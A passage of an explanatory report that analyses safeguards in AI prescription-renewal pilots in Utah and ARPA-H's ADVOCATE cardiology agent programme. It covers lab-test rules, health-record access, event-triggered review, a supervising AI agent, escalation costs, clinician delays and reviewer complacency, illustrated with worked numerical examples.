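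The steroid rules address two dangers. A short course treats a particular flare-up, so a patient who wants another probably has a new problem that a doctor should assess. Long-term prednisone can raise glucose and thin the bones. It also suppresses the adrenal glands, which make the body's own steroid hormones, so a patient who stops suddenly can collapse. The memorandum calls for physicians to evaluate all three effects. It does not specify what happens to the supply if the patient can't get an appointment by day 60, and withholding the tablets could be more dangerous than renewing them. Day 60 is also rather late for a patient with diabetes, whose glucose may rise on the first afternoon of treatment.

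Chlorthalidone can lower sodium within weeks, so an early blood test makes sense for a new user. It would be less useful for a patient who has taken the drug safely for years and then gets a stomach infection. The proposed wording is also unclear about whether the test should come before or after the first refill.

Utah has adopted at least part of the memorandum. It removed flecainide from the formulary, as proposed, and also removed butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets. The Office's public list of contract changes includes both removals and the new rule for advancing by drug group, but none of the schedules. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board mention "clarification of process on certain drugs", which could refer to the schedules. The Office's director can also amend Doctronic's safety protocol in writing, and the memorandum asked the company only to document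 that the safeguards were in place. The schedules may therefore be in use, but the public record does not confirm it, and Utah has published no results that would show how well they work.

### Access to health records

Software cannot require a recent kidney test unless it has some way to see the result. The Office's memorandum considered three options for Doctronic:

- **Option A** would require records. The software could renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's health record through a national exchange network, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment, after which Doctronic would keep its own record.
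- **Option B** would encourage patients to share their record or book the appointment. If they declined, Doctronic would record why, for example because they had no previous doctor, had privacy concerns or ran into a technical problem.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

The Office recommended Option B. It expected Option A to add only modest safety, and it considered the information available under Option B comparable to what several conventional kinds of renewal rely on. It also wanted the data the pilot would generate. The Office warned that Option A would make renewals harder for many patients to get, citing an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider (national estimates range from about 10% to 25%). This is a serious objection to Option A, since a patient without a doctor may have no record to retrieve.

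Option A would also protect patients less than its name suggests. A telehealth appointment creates a record, but a clinician cannot measure creatinine over video. Unless the clinician orders a test, the record might contain little more than what the patient already told the software.

Option B would help show why patients decline. If most have a technical problem, Doctronic could fix it, but if most have no doctor, a strict requirement would deny them access. But the patients who decline may be the ones whose records matter most. For example, someone whose doctor has just refused to renew a drug has an obvious reason to keep the notes private.

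The laboratory rule for anticoagulants is hard to combine with purely voluntary record sharing. A patient taking apixaban could decline to share a record but would still need a kidney result on file, so Doctronic would have to get it some other way. It would be simpler to require records only for drugs whose dose depends on test results and leave them optional for others, such as antihistamines. The state's slides list "improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the pilot's enhancements, which suggests that Utah adopted some version of the proposal.

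Utah has not published a comparison of renewals with and without records. Indirect support comes from a California study by Hurley-Kim and colleagues, in which pharmacists who had the clinic's full record found many overdue tests and wrong doses.

How soon the software can detect a rise in the 82-year-old's creatinine depends on when someone tests him and when the software next retrieves his record. On day 0 the record shows a reassuring creatinine of 1.1. If an urgent-care clinic measures 2.2 on day 24, the result may enter the record that afternoon, but a service that retrieves records only at renewal will not find it until day 90.

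### Reopening the decision when something happens

A renewal service could instead review a prescription as soon as new information arrives, such as a hospital discharge, a new interacting drug or an abnormal test result, even if the patient still has two months of tablets left.

The service would keep a list of patients with a current drug supply and receive notices about them from hospitals, pharmacies and laboratories. A fixed rule would check each notice against the patient's drugs. If the notice affected one of those drugs, the service would send the case to a clinician. For example, it would refer an 82-year-old man taking apixaban if his creatinine rose above 1.5 mg/dL, because his dose should then be halved.

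After the clinician's decision, the patient needs a call, a new prescription and clear instructions to stop using his old tablets, because cancelling a future refill doesn't remove the ones he already has. With the urgent-care result from day 24, the 82-year-old could be on the right dose by day 25 rather than day 90. But if he stays at home instead of going to urgent care, nobody tests him and the service receives no notice.

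Some of the necessary connections already exist. Since 2021, federal rules have required most US hospitals to send an electronic notice to a patient's primary care practitioner at admission and discharge, but a renewal service would not automatically receive those notices. The service could find a newly prescribed interacting drug by checking the fill record weekly instead of only at renewal.

Suppose half of all changes produce a notice and the service acts on it within two days. The other half wait for a renewal, with the 84-day average delay calculated earlier for quarterly checks that catch seven changes in ten. The overall average is:

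0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 84 = 43 days

That halves the delay, but the estimate is probably optimistic. Changes that produce no notice are often ones nobody has tested for, and a renewal interview is likely to miss many of those too.

Notices also create work. If 10,000 patients each generate two a year, the service will receive about 55 a day. Forwarding one in ten would give clinicians five or six cases a day, which seems manageable, but forwarding every hospital discharge and slightly abnormal result could overwhelm them. A discharge is a reason to find out what the hospital changed, but automatically stopping an anticoagulant after every discharge would be a mistake because the patient usually still needs the drug.

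Utah's published descriptions of its renewal pilots include no trigger that reopens a decision between requests. The Office describes an emergency rule for its acne and pelvic-health pilots. After a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and physicians must resume reviewing every case. This rule protects later patients from software faults, but it would not alert anyone if a patient's kidneys were failing.

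### A second AI system as supervisor

The most closely supervised design comes from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research. On 13 January, the agency announced ADVOCATE, a programme to develop AI for managing heart disease (American Hospital Association, 2026). The programme would develop an AI agent, software that carries out a series of tasks with some independence, for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. According to ARPA-H, the agent would connect to patients' records, support diagnoses, write and modify prescriptions, and recommend when a human should step in. It would have more authority than any of Utah's renewal pilots, none of which lets software change a dose.

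ARPA-H's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Proposers' Day Special Notice* divides the work into three parts: an agent that deals with patients, a second agent that supervises it, and a plan for introducing both into health systems. The agency wants FDA authorisation for the technology and hopes eventually to extend it to all chronic conditions. It cites the shortage of specialists as a reason for the programme, and noted when announcing the contract winners that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. The winning teams still have to build the system, so nobody has yet shown that the supervising agent can prevent a wrong dose.

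Heart failure is a sensible condition to start with because patients can take useful measurements at home. A gain of two kilograms in a few days often means that fluid is building up, and patients can check their blood pressure with a cheap cuff. But several heart failure drugs can raise potassium to a dangerous level without causing symptoms, and detecting that takes a blood test. Even an agent that runs continuously may therefore have only a three-week-old potassium result.

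The supervising agent could check each prescription before the patient receives it, or it could look for patterns across thousands of patients, such as a sudden rise in doses after a software update. ARPA-H says the supervising agent would monitor clinical agents after health systems start using them, which could mean either. Looking for patterns can reveal a fault that affects many people, but may reveal it too late to protect the first few.

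Even a supervisor that checked every prescription would help less if it used the same incomplete record as the prescribing agent. Suppose the prescribing agent misses 10 of 100 unsafe doses, and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors it could recognise from the record. If it could recognise all 10, one unsafe dose would get through on average. But if 8 of the 10 happened because a kidney result was missing, the supervisor would miss those 8 as well, and an average of 8.2 would get through. To do much better, the supervisor would have to obtain information the prescribing agent lacked, for example by ordering a blood test or asking a nurse to call the patient.

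If the 82-year-old also had heart failure and weighed himself every morning, an agent like ADVOCATE's could notice that he had lost two kilograms by day 20 and that his blood pressure had dropped. It could ask about the infection, arrange a blood test for the next day and pass the result to a doctor. This is the only one of these designs that could detect the kidney failure without him having to contact anyone. He might feel too ill to weigh himself, so the agent would have to treat missing readings as a warning.

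### What escalation costs

All these designs pass some cases to a clinician. Suppose a service handles 10,000 renewals, and 1% of them are unsafe. Its software escalates 90% of the unsafe cases, a share called its sensitivity. It also approves 80% of the safe ones, which is its specificity. The results are:

- unsafe cases caught: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- unsafe cases missed: 100 − 90 = 10
- safe cases sent to clinicians: 9,900 × 0.20 = 1,980

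Clinicians would review 2,070 cases to find 90 unsafe ones, or about one in 23. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 173 hours, compared with 833 hours if clinicians reviewed all 10,000. The time saved depends heavily on how cautious the software is.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Unsafe cases caught | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases escalated | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
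| 80% | 95% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 48 |
| 90% | 80% | 90 | 10 | 1,980 | 173 |
| 95% | 60% | 95 | 5 | 3,960 | 338 |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom one catches five more unsafe cases and takes about 165 more hours, or 33 hours per extra case. That might be worthwhile for an anticoagulant but not for an antihistamine. The same software is also more efficient with higher-risk patients. If 5% of renewals were unsafe, it would escalate 450 unsafe cases and 1,900 safe ones, so clinicians would find a problem in about one in five escalated cases. A service could therefore set a cautious threshold for apixaban and a looser one for low-risk drugs.

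In the original example, a later review of a random tenth of the software's 7,930 approvals would include only about one of the 10 missed cases.

Physicians considered only 31% of Doctronic's early escalations overcautious, compared with 96% in this example. This may be because far more than 1% of requests needed a doctor's attention. Physicians may also have approved of escalations that would turn out to be unnecessary. For instance, it makes sense to ask for an overdue kidney test even though most results will be normal. Their agreement therefore can't be used to calculate how many unsafe renewals the software catches.

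The Office has said that companies must treat escalation as the software working correctly, and that its agreements give them no incentive to escalate less. The principle is good, but a company that pays the reviewing physicians still saves money when its software sends them fewer cases.

### When the answer comes too late

Escalation protects patients only if a clinician responds in time. Under Legion's agreement, urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within "24 business hours", according to TechRepublic. If that means 24 hours on working days, a request escalated at 5 pm on Friday should reach the queue by 5 pm on Monday. If it means three eight-hour working days, the limit is Wednesday evening. The patient may then wait longer for an answer. On its own page, the state promises "immediate review" for signs of mania or suicidal thoughts, which those patients need. That promise is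 hard to reconcile with TechRepublic's description.

A delay of a few days can matter even in less urgent cases. Someone who runs out of venlafaxine can have withdrawal symptoms after two or three missed days, and apixaban wears off even sooner. In the example of 10,000 renewals, if one in twenty of the 1,980 patients whose renewals were safe ran out while waiting, 99 people would miss doses of a suitable drug. That is more than the 90 whose unsafe renewals the software stopped, although the harms may not be equally serious.

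A small shortage of clinicians can create long delays. If a service escalates 2,070 cases a month but its clinicians can review only 1,900, the backlog grows by 170 a month. After six months, 1,020 patients are waiting, and a new case waits about 16 days for review. The service could put urgent cases first, but it would need to know which patients were about to run out of tablets as well as which might be in danger. It could also start each review a week or two before the tablets run out, which would avoid many gaps in treatment at almost no cost.

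### Reviewers who approve out of habit

A clinician who finds nothing wrong in 22 cases may pay less attention to the twenty-third. If reviewers stopped 80% of the 90 unsafe renewals that the software flagged, they would stop 72. If they began clicking "approve" out of habit and caught only half, they would stop 45. The other 55 of the original 100 unsafe renewals would go ahead, including 45 that the software had flagged.

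Reviewing every renewal may not solve this, because only one in 100 would be unsafe and reviewers would have even less reason to expect a problem. If physicians mostly confirm the software's recommendations, the early phases of the pilots could therefore make them look safer than they are.

A service can make reviews more reliable by giving the reviewer a specific reason, such as "last creatinine 14 months ago; vomiting this week", instead of a general warning. It can also hide the software's recommendation until the physician has decided. Another option is to mix invented unsafe cases with real ones and measure how many the reviewers catch, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A second independent reviewer, as in Nolla's pilot, helps if the first is careless, but not if both lack the same test result.

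### A short supply while the case waits

For many drugs, a service could release a few days' supply while a clinician reviews the case, rather than renewing the prescription in full or withholding the tablets. If it gave seven days of tablets to everyone it escalated, the 90 unsafe cases in the example would involve at most 630 patient-days at the wrong dose. With 90-day supplies, they could involve up to 8,100.

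Utah pharmacists can already dispense emergency refills, which serve a similar purpose. But if the last supply was for 90 days, the Office's summary of the rule seems to allow another 90, which is not a short supply. The Office's list of safeguards for the pilots does not include a short supply for escalated cases, so a patient may have to arrange an emergency refill separately.

A service would need different rules for different drugs:

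| Drug | Reason for escalation | Sensible action while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | Overdue kidney test, no bleeding | Supply a few days and arrange the test |
| Apixaban | Black stools or a severe headache | Send the patient for urgent care |
| Long-term prednisone | Missed physician visit | Supply enough to prevent a sudden stop |
| Lithium | Vomiting or diarrhoea | Contact a clinician the same day before the next dose |
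| Clozapine | Two or more missed days | Do not restart at the full dose |

The service should also allow only one short supply for each problem. Otherwise it could keep releasing a week of tablets at a time while the test remained overdue, until the patient had received the full 90-day renewal.

If the 82-year-old's request reached a physician on day 30, giving him seven more days of apixaban would probably be safer than stopping it. The kidneys remove only about a quarter of the drug, so his average level would have risen by roughly 17%. The greater danger is that he goes home with a week of tablets thinking the problem can wait. Because he has recently been vomiting and taking ibuprofen, he needs a kidney test that day, and somebody has to make sure he gets it.
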